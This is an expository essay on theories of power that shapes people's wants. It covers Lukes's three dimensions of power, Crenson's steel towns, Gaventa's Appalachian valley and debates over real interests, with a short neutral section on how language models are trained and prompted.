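# Power that shapes what people want, the idea of real interests, and AI persuasion

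## Three accounts of power over other people

In political theory, power over other people is the capacity to secure their compliance, for example by threatening them or controlling which complaints reach a meeting. Some theorists add a less visible case, in which people comply willingly because someone else has shaped what they believe and want. The British social theorist Steven Lukes gives the best-known account of this case in *Power* (2005), and calls it the third dimension of power. The book is a second edition that reprints his short 1974 book and adds chapters correcting and defending it. On his account, no open conflict arises, because the people who might have objected no longer want anything different.

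The numbering goes back to an argument among American social scientists in the 1950s and 1960s about who ran American cities.

### Who wins open decisions

In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter published a study of Atlanta, a city of half a million people that he called Regional City. He reported that a small circle of leaders agreed on most of the big questions and that ordinary residents had no voice in policy. Three years later C. Wright Mills made a similar case about the United States as a whole in *The Power Elite*.

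Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, replied in 1958 that neither man had tested his claim. He argued that a proper test needs a well-defined group, a fair sample of key decisions on which that group wants something other people oppose, and evidence that the group regularly gets its way. For *Who Governs?* (1961), he studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. He recorded who had proposed the winning alternative in each decision, who had vetoed someone else's proposal and whose proposals had failed, then added up each participant's successes and defeats. Different people prevailed in different areas, so he concluded that no single elite ruled the city. Political scientists call this conclusion pluralist.

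Dahl had already proposed in 1957 that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Such power is easy to detect in open conflict, because both sides have announced what they want and the outcome shows who prevailed. Nelson Polsby, who defended the method, compared open conflict to an experiment. He also argued that researchers should not assign people any interests beyond the ones they express. He warned that analysts who are allowed to do so can charge "false class consciousness" whenever a class disagrees with them, and no evidence could then count against their theory.

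In an invented case, a cannery in a small port wants to run night shifts all year. The workers' association objects, but the town council votes in the cannery's favor. A researcher using Dahl's method records one success for the cannery and one defeat for the association.

### What never comes to a vote

Counting decisions misses issues that never come up for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made this criticism in "Two Faces of Power" (1962), which Stone (2006) describes as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) gave the name "nondecision-making" to the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

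Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances, but they knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled every question by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. So they kept quiet, and their grievances went unaddressed without anyone ruling against them.

Suppose the port's council never votes on night shifts. The workers grumble to one another, but the cannery pays for the harbour, and every councillor can guess what would happen to a colleague who raised the subject. A researcher who only counted votes would miss the grievance, but one who listened to the workers in the bar would hear it and could ask what keeps it from reaching the council.

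That second researcher still needs to find people complaining. Lukes reports that Bachrach and Baratz, in their 1970 book, accepted that where there is no open or covert conflict, an observer must presume that people agree. They wrote that whether a universal consensus is genuine is a problem that perhaps "can only be fruitfully analysed by a philosopher". Their 1963 article, which discussed manipulated values, had arguably gone further, and pluralists had criticised them heavily before the book appeared.

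### What people want in the first place

Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account was incomplete for three reasons. One is that they treated a nondecision as a kind of decision that particular people make. But institutions can keep an issue out of politics through routine and inaction, without anyone choosing or even noticing the result, as a steel company in Gary, Indiana, did for years with air pollution.

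Lukes also rejected the assumption that power needs observable conflict. A can exercise power over B by making B do something B does not want to do, but also "by influencing, shaping or determining his very wants". Lukes called this the supreme exercise of power and said it is achieved through ordinary means such as the control of information, the mass media and the way adults bring up children.

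His remaining complaint was that if people who feel no grievance must have no interests at stake, a manipulated consensus is impossible by definition. People may accept their position because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or believe God ordained it, and none of these reasons shows that the position is good for them.

In another version of the port example, nobody complains about the night shift. The cannery's owners print the local newspaper and fund the school, and for two generations children have learned that night work is what dependable families do. Workers ask for the shift, but they sleep badly and fall ill more often than people elsewhere along the coast. Lukes would suspect power, but a town whose people had weighed the wages against the lost sleep and freely chosen the wages could look much the same to a visitor. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs evidence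 for a claim about what the workers would have wanted if the cannery had not shaped their upbringing. Lukes calls such a claim the relevant counterfactual.

Lukes's labels for the three positions, one-dimensional, two-dimensional and three-dimensional, are still used, though they annoy some of Dahl's admirers. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Dahl had discussed agenda control as early as 1953 and once showed how to derive some 14,000 types of influence. He also notes that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures in *Who Governs?*. This is a fair defence of Dahl's concept of power. Getting B to do what B would not otherwise do can include getting B to want it, and Lukes himself quotes Dahl's remark that leaders "also shape preferences". It is a weaker defence of Dahl's method, because a researcher who scores contested proposals will not find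 shaped preferences that way, even if the definition of power includes them.

### Preferences, interests and latent conflict

Much of the disagreement depends on how a few words are defined. Lukes uses "preference" to mean a lasting disposition to choose some states of affairs over others, which a person can rank against other such dispositions. A subjective interest is whatever people show they want. Dahl and Polsby identified these interests from the policies people supported, and Bachrach and Baratz also counted the grievances of people shut out of politics.

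People's real interests are what would be good for them, or what they would choose under better conditions, as opposed to what they now say they want. People have long disputed which definition is right and how anyone could know what someone's real interests are. In 1974 Lukes favoured the definition based on choice. He insisted that people subject to power must identify their own real interests, rather than have the powerful do it for them, and that they must do so under "relative autonomy", meaning independently of that power. He hoped this condition would stop rulers from claiming to know their subjects' interests better than the subjects did.

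Latent conflict is an unexpressed clash between the interests of the powerful and the real interests of other people. Lukes calls it latent because he assumes the two sides would want different things if the less powerful became aware of their interests. The contented port contains a latent conflict if its workers would refuse the night shift once free of the cannery's influence, but not if they would still take it.

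### A map of related terms

Lukes placed power among several related concepts, most of which he took from Bachrach and Baratz. They had illustrated these concepts with a hypothetical Southern town whose white residents respond to a federal court's order to desegregate. Bachrach and Baratz used "power" both for the whole group of concepts and for compliance under threat. Lukes renamed the narrower sense "coercion", and the table uses his term.

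| Term | How A prevails over B | In the Southern town |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | B fears a threatened penalty | Officials fear a contempt charge, and businessmen fear a boycott |
| Force | A takes away B's choice | A defiant official goes to jail |
| Manipulation | B complies without recognising the source or nature of the demand | Most residents conform, hardly aware that they have changed |
| Influence | B changes course with no threat of severe penalty | People who dislike the order follow neighbours they respect |
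| Authority | B finds the demand reasonable by B's own values | Moderates accept the order, or at least the court's right to give it |

The 1974 scheme classifies A's effects on B by two questions. The main one is whether their interests conflict. If they do, A's effect on B is power, whether the conflict is observable or latent. Coercion, force and manipulation are all forms of power, while influence and authority can occur with or without it. For example, a commander whose soldiers share his aims has authority over them but, on this scheme, no power. The second question is whether A relies on penalties. Power is also a form of influence when it works without penalties, but not when it depends on them.

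Bachrach and Baratz classify manipulation inconsistently. They write in the text of their article that it involves a conflict of values, but their summary of the Southern town lists it as involving none. The inconsistency is understandable, because people who do not notice a demand will not resist it. No conflict is then visible, and whether a hidden one exists depends on what those people's interests are.

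Philosophers have not settled what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, reviews several rival accounts. An influential one, by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence. That account fits subliminal messages, but it fits nagging poorly because the person being nagged knows what is going on. Another disputed case is a surgeon who tells a patient that 90% of people survive an operation instead of saying that 10% die, knowing that the first wording makes consent more likely. Both statements are true. A serviceable definition is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its weaknesses, whereas rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence for the person to assess. The surgeon's statement does some of both, since it gives the patient accurate evidence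 in a wording that can exploit a weakness in reasoning.

Lukes thought rational persuasion both is and is not a form of power. When A persuades B with reasons, A causes B to think something B would not otherwise have thought. But B accepts those reasons autonomously, so one could equally say that the reasons changed B's mind and A merely supplied them. Lukes saw no way to resolve this.

### The definition of 1974 and its revision

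Lukes held that all three views share one definition of power, in which A exercises power over B when A affects B in a manner contrary to B's interests. The views differ on what counts as B's interests. Dahl counts only the policies B openly supports, Bachrach and Baratz also count B's unheard grievances, and Lukes also counts real interests that B may not recognise.

By 2005 he thought the definition "entirely unsatisfactory". It described the exercise of power, but power is a capacity that its holder may never use. A judge who can impose the death penalty has that power even in years when no capital case comes to court. The definition also made harm essential to power, although teachers and parents often use their power over children for the children's good. Finally, under the definition, each person has a single set of interests, but most people have several that conflict, such as the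 cannery worker's interests in sleep and in wages.

Lukes now wrote that a better definition of power would refer to agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. He said his 1974 book had really been about domination, which is only one kind of power. He has held to this view since. In a preface that the magazine Circus Bazaar published in 2025, he describes social power as the capacity to secure compliance, whether that helps the people who comply, harms them or does neither.

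Baldwin argues that the repair is incomplete because Lukes still requires power to benefit the powerful. This makes it hard to describe Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, or parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college, as cases of power. The objection seems to read Lukes's new general definition too strictly. The definition joins furthering one's own interests and affecting other people's with "and/or", so a person who does only the second still qualifies. The objection is stronger against Lukes's account of domination, which he finds wherever power harms its subjects and "furthers, or does not harm," the interests of the powerful. That account excludes rulers who ruin themselves along with their subjects, and it is not obvious why it should.

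In his revision, Lukes removed harm from the definition of power but kept it in the third dimension, which he still describes as working against people's interests by misleading them. Evidence that a newspaper, a school or a machine has changed what people want therefore shows an effect, and perhaps a capacity to produce it. Anyone who calls this domination must also say which of those people's interests it harmed.

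### How a language model is made

Conversational machines are a recent means of changing minds, and people can affect what such a machine tells its users at several stages. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. The trained model can continue almost any text, in the voice of almost any author, and it reproduces many of the opinions and habits in that writing. Post-training then sets how it behaves in conversation. The developer supplies examples of good replies. People, or other models following written guidelines, also compare replies and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, software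 can score the replies automatically. Finally, the company that runs a service gives the model instructions without changing the numbers. It places a text called a system prompt before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to give the model a role, set its tone or rule out a subject. The service may also add search results or notes from the user's earlier conversations. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, and the new wording can reach every user the same day.

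## How to show that power has shaped what people want

A researcher has to say what people would otherwise have wanted. Open conflict already shows this, which Lukes thinks is one reason so many theorists insist that power needs conflict. If nobody objects, the researcher needs other grounds for the claim. The researcher must also identify a mechanism, meaning the steps by which A's action or inaction changed B's wants.

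Neither evidence for a counterfactual nor evidence of a mechanism is enough alone. A researcher might find that workers in one port ask for night shifts while workers in the next port refuse them. This is evidence for a counterfactual, but the next port may simply have better-paid day work. Or the researcher might show that the cannery's newspaper has praised night work for forty years. This is a possible mechanism, but it had little effect if the workers read only the football results.

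A further complication arises when several influences push the same way. Suppose the newspaper and the school would each have been enough to make night work respectable. Night work would still have become respectable without either one alone, so a simple "but for" test rules out both as causes. Lukes therefore distinguishes an effective exercise of power, which makes a difference by itself, from an operative one, which would have been sufficient but occurs alongside other sufficient influences. In the operative case, the researcher has to ask what people would have wanted without any of the sufficient influences, because removing only one may show no effect even though together they matter a great deal.

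### Studying things that do not happen

Polsby thought the attempt was hopeless. For every event, he wrote in 1963, infinitely many alternatives did not occur, and somebody has to choose which of them matter. Dahl's New Haven method has a reasonable chance of finding outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but if the researcher chooses outcomes that residents never asked for, the choice reflects the researcher's own opinions. Raymond Wolfinger, another defender of the pluralists, raised a sharper objection in 1971. Suppose a theory predicts how people would behave if left to themselves, and they behave differently. Either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

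Lukes replied that power can exist even when it is hard to show. This is true but doesn't help researchers find it. He also argued, more usefully, that inaction can have consequences that a researcher can specify. For example, if a company's open support would have put a subject on the council's agenda, its silence helps explain why the subject never got there.

Comparing similar places is the best way to resolve Wolfinger's dilemma. A mistaken theory of what people want should be about equally wrong in two similar towns. If people act as the theory predicts in one town, but not in the other, where a single employer dominates, the employer is a more likely explanation than an error in the theory.

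Even then, people can be quiet for many reasons. Lukes reproduces a checklist by the sociologist Charles Tilly, who asked why subordinate people do not rebel continuously. They may be rebelling in secret, or getting enough in return to put up with their position. Their pursuit of esteem or identity may tie them to arrangements that exploit them. Force and inertia may hold them in place, or they may lack the means to resist. They may also be unaware of their true interests. Tilly's last answer was "all of the above", and Lukes agrees. Only unawareness clearly requires the third dimension of power, so a researcher who wants to show that this kind of power is at work has to rule out several other explanations.

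### Two steel towns

Lukes's model for this kind of research is *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Crenson asked why many American cities took so long to treat dirty air as a political issue. He first showed that pollution levels and the make-up of the population did not fully explain the differences between cities. He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air, and found that East Chicago acted in 1949 while Gary did not act until 1962.

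US Steel had built Gary, and the city owed its prosperity to the company, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. In Crenson's account, US Steel delayed the issue of air pollution for years mainly by doing nothing. People anticipated how the company would react, and its reputation was enough to stop them from raising the issue. When campaigners raised it, executives agreed that air pollution was terrible but took no position. One campaigner later regretted that there had never been a fight, because a fight might have accomplished something. The threat of state or federal action eventually helped force the city to address the issue, and the company influenced the contents of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

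Lukes thinks Crenson justified both parts of the claim. The counterfactual is that people would rather not be poisoned, other things being equal. In East Chicago, where no single firm dominated, similar people acted on that preference. The mechanism is the company's reputation, which discouraged people from testing it.

But Gary also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance. Crenson had reason to think this mattered, because American party machines offered benefits to particular people or groups, whereas the benefits of clean air are small and spread across everyone. A comparison of only these two cities therefore can't separate the effect of the party from the effect of the company.

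To test his explanation more widely, Crenson analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. The pollution issue tended to do badly where industry had a reputation for power, where industry kept silent about the issue, and where people were preoccupied with business and industrial development. Strong parties generally held the issue back, but they helped it along in cities where industry had a high reputation for power. Crenson's explanation was that these parties wanted to bargain for industry's influence. This exception is hard to reconcile with Gary, which had a strong party and a very powerful company. If the pattern held there, the party should have helped the issue along. Either US Steel accounts for even more of the delay than the simple comparison suggests, or the pattern is unreliable.

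The statistics give some reason to doubt the pattern. Lukes concedes in a note that the highest correlation is 0.61 and that most lie between 0.20 and 0.40. In a simple comparison of two measures, a correlation of 0.40 means one accounts for 16% of the variation in the other, and 0.20 means 4%. With 51 cities, a correlation below about 0.28 also fails the usual test of statistical significance. Lukes judges Crenson's hypotheses highly plausible and says the evidence does not contradict them but supports them only weakly.

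Critics have offered other explanations. Kenneth Newton complained that measuring power through reputation led Crenson to concentrate on the motives of industrialists and politicians and neglect impersonal causes, such as forms of city government that are bad at handling air pollution. Dowding, Dunleavy and colleagues argue in *Rational choice and community power structures* that pluralists and their radical critics both misread power because they ignore collective action problems. Everyone in a smoky town gains from clean air whether or not they campaign for it, so each resident has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. There may then be no campaign even though everyone wants clean air and nobody has shaped what they want.

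This is a serious rival explanation, and Crenson partly accepted it when he observed that the costs of pollution control fall heavily on industry while the benefits are diffuse. But it does not explain the thirteen-year gap between East Chicago and Gary, because residents of both cities had the same reason to wait for one another. Something else must have made the problem harder to overcome in Gary, and the dominance of one firm is a reasonable candidate.

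Crenson made a good case that US Steel kept a grievance about pollution out of politics in Gary, but a much weaker case that it stopped people from having the grievance. Lukes places the study on the border between the second and third views of power. It goes beyond Bachrach and Baratz because Crenson examined inaction as well as decisions, and the power of institutions as well as individuals. Crenson also suggested that local institutions affect "what people choose to care about", but his best evidence is about an issue that failed to reach the agenda. Gary had anti-pollution activists who knew what they wanted, and *Environmental Inequalities* (Hurley, 2009), a history of pollution in the city from 1945 to 1980, gives separate chapters to middle-class, working-class and African American environmentalism.

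The counterfactual also depends on Lukes's assumption that cleaner air would not cause unemployment. If it would have led to layoffs, a steelworker who kept quiet may simply have preferred his wages. Lukes later answered that the workers' best interest was to have both jobs and clean air, which would require pollution controls throughout the United States so that no town lost out by adopting them. This may well be right, but it changes the comparison from what Gary would have done without US Steel's dominance to what it would have done under different national laws. East Chicago is not evidence of that, because it had the same national laws as Gary.

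### What people do when control loosens

Researchers can also watch what people do when the pressure on them eases. In his *Prison Notebooks*, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci thought that a subordinate group may hold two conceptions of the world at once. It borrows one from another group and affirms it in words. The other is its own and appears in its actions "occasionally and in flashes", when its members act together. The borrowed conception prevails in "normal times", so Lukes proposes looking at abnormal ones. Gramsci's example was the French Revolution, which violently interrupted the Church's contact with believers and caused it incalculable losses. Lukes adds Czechoslovakia in 1968, when a reforming Communist government relaxed censorship and Czechs began to criticise the system openly, until Soviet-led troops invaded that August.

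Dowding's *Three‐Dimensional Power* (2006) gives a philosophical reason for giving more weight to what people do than to what they say. An observer who takes what philosophers call the intentional stance explains and predicts people's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them. On this view, people have no privileged access to their own reasons, so an observer may notice that they are acquiescing in their own domination when they do not see it themselves. This weakens Polsby's objection to outsiders, although an observer can still attribute the wrong desires.

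A sudden change of behaviour can have more than one explanation. Czechs who spoke up in 1968 may have discovered new wants, or they may have wanted the same things for twenty years and been afraid to say so, which is how the political scientist James Scott interprets much quiet compliance. Fear seems the more likely explanation when behaviour changes within weeks, because deeply shaped wants ought to last for a while after the shaping stops. Another difficulty is that when one influence ends, another usually begins. French revolutionaries closed churches and promoted cults of their own, so Catholics who lapsed in the 1790s did so under new pressure.

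Less dramatic evidence comes from how people treat opportunities in ordinary times. The anthropologist M. N. Srinivas found that low castes in India could rise within a generation or two by giving up meat and alcohol and adopting Brahmin rites, often after they had acquired some wealth. He called this Sanskritization. Lukes concludes that people were seizing chances to move up behind an apparent agreement on a fixed hierarchy, which observers have often taken for a genuine consensus on values unlike their own. He recognises the objection that people who try to rise in a hierarchy accept it, and answers that caste doctrine held rank to be hereditary and forbade this kind of rise. So these castes did not accept their own place, but a caste that adopts Brahmin customs to outrank its neighbours has, if anything, endorsed the ranking.

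Elections may have done more to weaken the principle. In a village that A. H. Somjee studied, respect for age, caste cohesion and the standing of families all declined over five successive council elections. This fits the view that deference had depended on who held power, although much else was changing in Indian villages at the time.

Leaving Hinduism is a clearer rejection of the caste hierarchy than trying to rise within it. Untouchables, whom caste rules ranked lowest, converted at various times to Islam, Christianity and Buddhism, all of which proclaimed some form of equality. In 1956 B. R. Ambedkar led a mass conversion to Buddhism, twenty years after declaring in a speech that his self-respect could not assimilate Hinduism. Lukes rightly considers these conversions stronger evidence than Sanskritization. But they do not show whether the converts had once accepted their rank or had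 always hated it and lacked a way out, and only in the first case had anything shaped their wants. They also provide little evidence about the people who stayed. Caste divisions persisted among Christian and Muslim converts, perhaps because old habits outlived the doctrine or because higher-ranking converts kept enforcing the divisions. Lukes accepts that such indirect evidence will never be conclusive.

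### A company's valley

John Gaventa, who studied with Lukes at Oxford, made a longer attempt to trace the process in one place. In *Power and Powerlessness* (Gaventa, 1982), he studied the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining district on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, to find out why people facing glaring inequality seemed so rarely to rebel.

A British company, the American Association, owned about 85% of the valley, or 50,000 acres, according to Southern Exposure's *In Appalachia*, a magazine article from the early 1970s. In Claiborne County, Tennessee, it held 17% of the land surface and perhaps 90% of the coal reserves, yet in 1970 its land brought in only 3% of local revenue. The company refused to consider releasing half an acre for a health clinic. Its general manager announced that the people would be better off leaving.

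The article also describes how the company gained its position. In the late nineteenth century its agents bought land for as little as fifty cents an acre, and reportedly traded a hog rifle for a whole mountain. Between 1888 and 1892 British investors put $20 million into the nearby boom town of Middlesborough, where the company held controlling interests in the banks, industry and railways. Its founder, Alexander Arthur, preached progress and civilisation. In 1891 townspeople held a three-hour mass meeting to thank the company's officers.

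Gaventa argued that power of this kind accumulates. Over generations it brings some issues and voices into politics and suppresses others, until people may accept an unjust arrangement and even defend it. Unlike Crenson's correlations, his history provides a sequence of events through which acceptance might have developed. But many of those events would have kept people quiet without changing their minds. Southern Exposure reported that the company twice evicted Lewis Lowe, a retired miner, once giving him, his wife and six children three days to leave in the dead of winter. A tenant in that position has good reason to keep quiet, whatever he thinks of his landlord. Other residents were still angry when they told the magazine how agents had tricked their families off the land or burned them out. They had plainly not come to believe that the company deserved its property. The thankful crowd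 of 1891 is better evidence of belief, but many in it were profiting from the boom.

Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley*, later took up a similar criticism, crediting Scott with the point that he may have overlooked resistance that residents hid from researchers like him. Meanwhile, two large community organisations had grown from small groups in places that mining interests controlled, and they campaigned against destructive mining and unequal taxes. In 2016, about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties, once a union and Democratic area, chose Donald Trump. Gaventa thinks that researchers miss the local organising if they look only at presidential elections, but may exaggerate its overall effect if they look at nothing else.

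The two organisations began with activist research into who owned the land. Residents demanded more once they had better information, which is some evidence that they would have demanded more earlier if they had been better informed. But the researchers also mobilised people around their findings, which would have helped even residents who already knew who owned the land.

Gaventa and Schwartzman (2026), in *Power and Just Transitions*, returned to the valley after coal's decline and found that new forms of power had emerged while old ones remained. Residents never had a period free of both, so the decline could not show what they would want once the old power had gone. *Extending Gaventa* raises a more radical doubt by applying the ideas of the French philosopher Michel Foucault to the same study. Foucault thought that power helps to make people who they are, including their interests, so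 there may be no untouched wants underneath to recover. Even then, a researcher can compare what people want under one set of powers with what similar people want under another, which is all that Crenson's comparison of Gary with East Chicago required.

### Whether anyone can induce resignation

An adaptive preference is a want that someone has adjusted to fit what seems possible, as when the fox who could not reach the grapes decided they were sour. Adaptive preferences seem to be a promising mechanism for the third dimension of power, since people who have stopped wanting something will not fight for it. But people also adapt to limits that nobody imposed, such as bad knees or bad weather, so finding an adaptive preference does not show that someone else produced it.

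Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, raised this difficulty by asking whether Lukes was offering a purposive explanation, in which rulers set out to make their subjects resigned, or a functional one, in which subjects are resigned because it benefits their rulers. A functional explanation accounts for the resignation by its effect, so showing that rulers benefit is not enough. It also needs a feedback mechanism, a process by which that benefit keeps the resignation going.

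Elster found the purposive version implausible too. He held that resignation is essentially a by-product, a state nobody can bring about deliberately because the attempt gets in the way, as it does when someone tries hard to be spontaneous.

Lukes replied, first, that he saw no reason to think resignation is always a by-product, or that manipulation cannot produce it, provided there is evidence that it did in the particular case. Second, he denied that power must be deliberate, so people could shape what others want without meaning to, even if Elster were right about intentions. Third, he thought feedback mechanisms might well exist, which would rescue the functional explanation.

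The reply about by-products seems right. Elster's point is strongest for states that people try to produce in themselves. Trying to fall asleep keeps a person awake, but a parent can deliberately put a child to sleep. A ruler who wants resigned subjects needs only to keep them from noticing the effort, or to start before they are old enough to notice. The reply about feedback is incomplete, since Lukes does not specify the process, but such processes are easy to imagine. In the port, suppose the cannery advertises only in newspapers that cover it favorably. Those papers survive, critical ones close, and after thirty years readers have never seen a complaint about night work in print. The cannery's benefit has then helped to sustain the opinions that benefit it, although nobody planned to make the workers content. A researcher could use the advertising accounts to check each step.

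John Stuart Mill described a more deliberate mechanism. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869) he argued that men wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and used the whole force of education to get one. Girls learned from their earliest years that their nature was to submit and to live for others. A wife depended on her husband for every pleasure and for her social standing, so attracting men became the main aim of a girl's upbringing. Men then taught women that meekness was attractive. Researchers can investigate each of these steps, for example through schoolbooks or property law. Lukes prefers this sort of account to the one given by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who held that the social order leaves lasting dispositions in people's bodies, shaping how they stand, speak and feel without their being aware of it. Lukes wonders whether this is more than a suggestive metaphor.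 He also doubts that such dispositions are as hard to change as Bourdieu believed, since decades of feminism have probably changed how young women hold and use their bodies.

The best-known figures on adaptation come from Bengal. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people about their health. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although women had markedly worse health and nutrition than men. The economist Amartya Sen, whose account Lukes repeats, concluded that quietly accepting deprivation makes people report less dissatisfaction.

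Almost all of the gap between widowers and widows comes from the answer "indifferent", which 45.6% of widowers gave and no widows did. Only 2.9% of widowers and 2.5% of widows called themselves ill. Widows therefore reported illness about as often as widowers, which is surprisingly rare given their worse health, but never reported indifferent health. We would expect these answers if women had learned to treat poor health as normal, or if they thought it improper to complain to an official. The survey measured what people reported about their health, not what they wanted, and it contains no evidence about who or what had lowered their expectations.

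The philosopher Martha Nussbaum adds cases from India. One woman, whose alcoholic husband beat her and wasted their money, had no sense that he was wronging her. Another did heavy labour at a brick kiln where women were never promoted and could not learn the skills that men learned, and she regarded this as natural. Nussbaum attributes such attitudes to "lifelong socialization and absence of information". Lukes replies that this phrase needs to be spelled out before it can show that power was at work. At the kiln, a researcher would want to know who decided that women could not learn the skilled jobs, what reasons they gave, and whether women at kilns with other rules saw this differently.

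Nussbaum does have some evidence of the last kind. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, women who joined development groups quickly stopped approving of traditions of deference that had once seemed good to them. Lukes finds this compelling, provided no third party was pressuring the members. That condition is hard to meet, because development groups have organisers with their own views about deference. The speed of the change is also ambiguous. The women may have dropped beliefs that others had instilled in them, or they may have found, for the first time, company in which it was safe to disagree.

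## What people's "real interests" could be

To show that a company or a school has harmed people by changing what they want, a researcher needs a standard of what is good for them, and choosing one is partly a moral decision. Lukes points out that calling a policy "in your interest" already implies that there is a reason to adopt it, though other reasons may outweigh it. He also links each view of power to a political outlook. Roughly, liberals accept people's wants as they are, reformists also count the wants that the political system hides, and radicals suspect that the system produced the wants.

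The proposed standards are easiest to compare by applying them to one case. Suppose the cannery's packers are about to vote on forming a union, and one of them, Marta, intends to vote no. A union would probably win limits on night shifts and a small pay rise, minus dues, but the owners might move the plant in response. Marta's father lost his savings in a strike thirty years ago, and the cannery's newspaper has printed nothing good about unions since. She also likes her foreman and hates meetings.

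### Choice as the standard

The simplest standard is present wants, under which a policy is in Marta's interest if she wants it. Dahl and Polsby used this standard, and its advantage is that nobody can overrule her. But wants depend on beliefs, which can be wrong. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Marta may likewise think union leaders can call a strike whenever they please, when the rules require a ballot. Few theorists deny that such mistakes matter, but theorists disagree about how much of a person's outlook anyone can correct before the resulting choice is no longer hers.

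In 1972, the American political theorist William Connolly proposed a modest correction, that policy x is more in Marta's interest than policy y if she would choose the results of x after experiencing both. She still decides what is in her interest, but only after living for some years with a union and some years without one.

Nobody can run this test exactly, because a town has only one history. Workers who have moved between union and non-union plants come closest to running it. A deeper problem is that the experiences would change the person comparing them. After five years in a union, Marta might have close friends on its committee, and after five years without one she might be a forewoman. Some experiences also damage a person's ability to make the comparison, as when an addict who has tried sobriety goes back to the drug.

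Lukes's 1974 standard removes an influence instead of adding experience. A policy is in Marta's real interest if she would choose it under relative autonomy, and in particular independently of the cannery's power. The test is how she would vote if the owners could not dismiss her or close the plant in revenge, and if she had grown up reading a newspaper they did not own. She might vote yes, or she might vote no because she hates meetings. If she voted no, Lukes would have to accept that staying out is in her real interest.

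R. A. Young objected that people free from others' power do not necessarily do what is good for them. This is clearly right, since a hermit can drink himself to death. Lukes could add good information and clear thinking to his conditions, or he could accept that "real interest" means only what a person would freely choose.

The British sociologist Ted Benton raised a different difficulty in 1981, which he called the paradox of emancipation. If the cannery has distorted Marta's judgement, she cannot recognise her real interests until she escapes its influence, but she has no reason to escape until she recognises them. If a political movement frees her, it may replace the cannery's influence with its own. The paradox is insoluble only if the cannery's control is nearly total. Marta may have a cousin in a union plant, or notice that a firm the newspaper described as ruined is still hiring. People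 can correct one belief at a time with the help of others they have good reason to trust.

Benton's other objection is more damaging. Lukes lets Marta identify her own interests, but the observer still chooses the conditions in which she does it. Why should her choice when free of the cannery count for more than her choice when she feels secure, or when she is thinking of her family or her God? Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) lists Lukes's reliance on hypothetical desires among the main criticisms of his theory. Nobody can observe such desires directly, so an observer has to judge what they would be.

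American labour law shows how much depends on the conditions under which people choose. In 1948 the National Labor Relations Board, which supervises union elections, compared an election to a laboratory experiment for discovering employees' uninhibited wishes. That same year it allowed employers to make workers attend anti-union speeches during working hours, but in 2024 it banned this. The two rulings reflect different ideas of an uninhibited choice, and the workers voting chose neither idea. The best answer to Benton seems to be that choosing the conditions is a value judgement, but the people who choose them do not decide how workers vote and can still be surprised by the result.

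Alan Bradshaw argued in 1976 that Lukes's imagined chooser is hardly a social being. Without the cannery's power, Marta would still be subject to the power of her husband, her priest and the union organiser, and removing theirs too would take away many of the relationships that shaped her wants. This is a good objection to a standard of complete autonomy, but Lukes asked only for relative autonomy. The researcher can imagine Marta without the cannery's influence but with her family, language and faith. Even that is difficult, because her father's dread of strikes is part of her family history but also comes from the way the cannery broke the strike. The researcher has to decide whether the imagined Marta still grew up with that dread.

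### Class interests and basic needs

Marxists have often defined interests by people's economic position instead of their choices. A class's interests are the aims its members would pursue if they correctly understood their place in the economy. In an influential 1923 account, the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács distinguished what workers actually think from the consciousness a theorist can attribute to them. Marta lives by selling her labour, and the owners profit by paying less for it. On this view, organising is in her class interest, and her opposition to it is false consciousness. Nicos Poulantzas, a Marxist whom Lukes criticises, defined power as a class's capacity to realise its objective interests.

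Polsby's complaint that no evidence could count against such a theory is strongest here, because its defenders can always put Marta's disagreement down to false consciousness. Marxists also disagree about what workers' interests are. Lenin thought that workers left to themselves would get only as far as trade unionism, which fell short of their interest in revolution. Adam Przeworski, in an interpretation of Gramsci that Lukes reports, argued that a few individuals can be mistaken but mass delusions do not last. On his account, wage-earners consent to capitalism while they can act as if it will improve their material conditions, and this consent fits their real interests. If he is right, packers who vote no because they fear for the plant may understand their position perfectly well.

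A class's interests can also differ from those of its members. When membership is voluntary and the union wins a pay rise for everyone, Marta would be best off financially if her workmates organised and she paid no dues.

Theories of basic needs begin with what any decent life requires. Len Doyal and Ian Gough, in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), argued that everyone needs physical health and autonomy, because people cannot pursue their other goals successfully without them. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, or real opportunities to do or be something, such as being healthy or planning one's own life. On either account, a policy is in Marta's interest if it helps secure these things for her.

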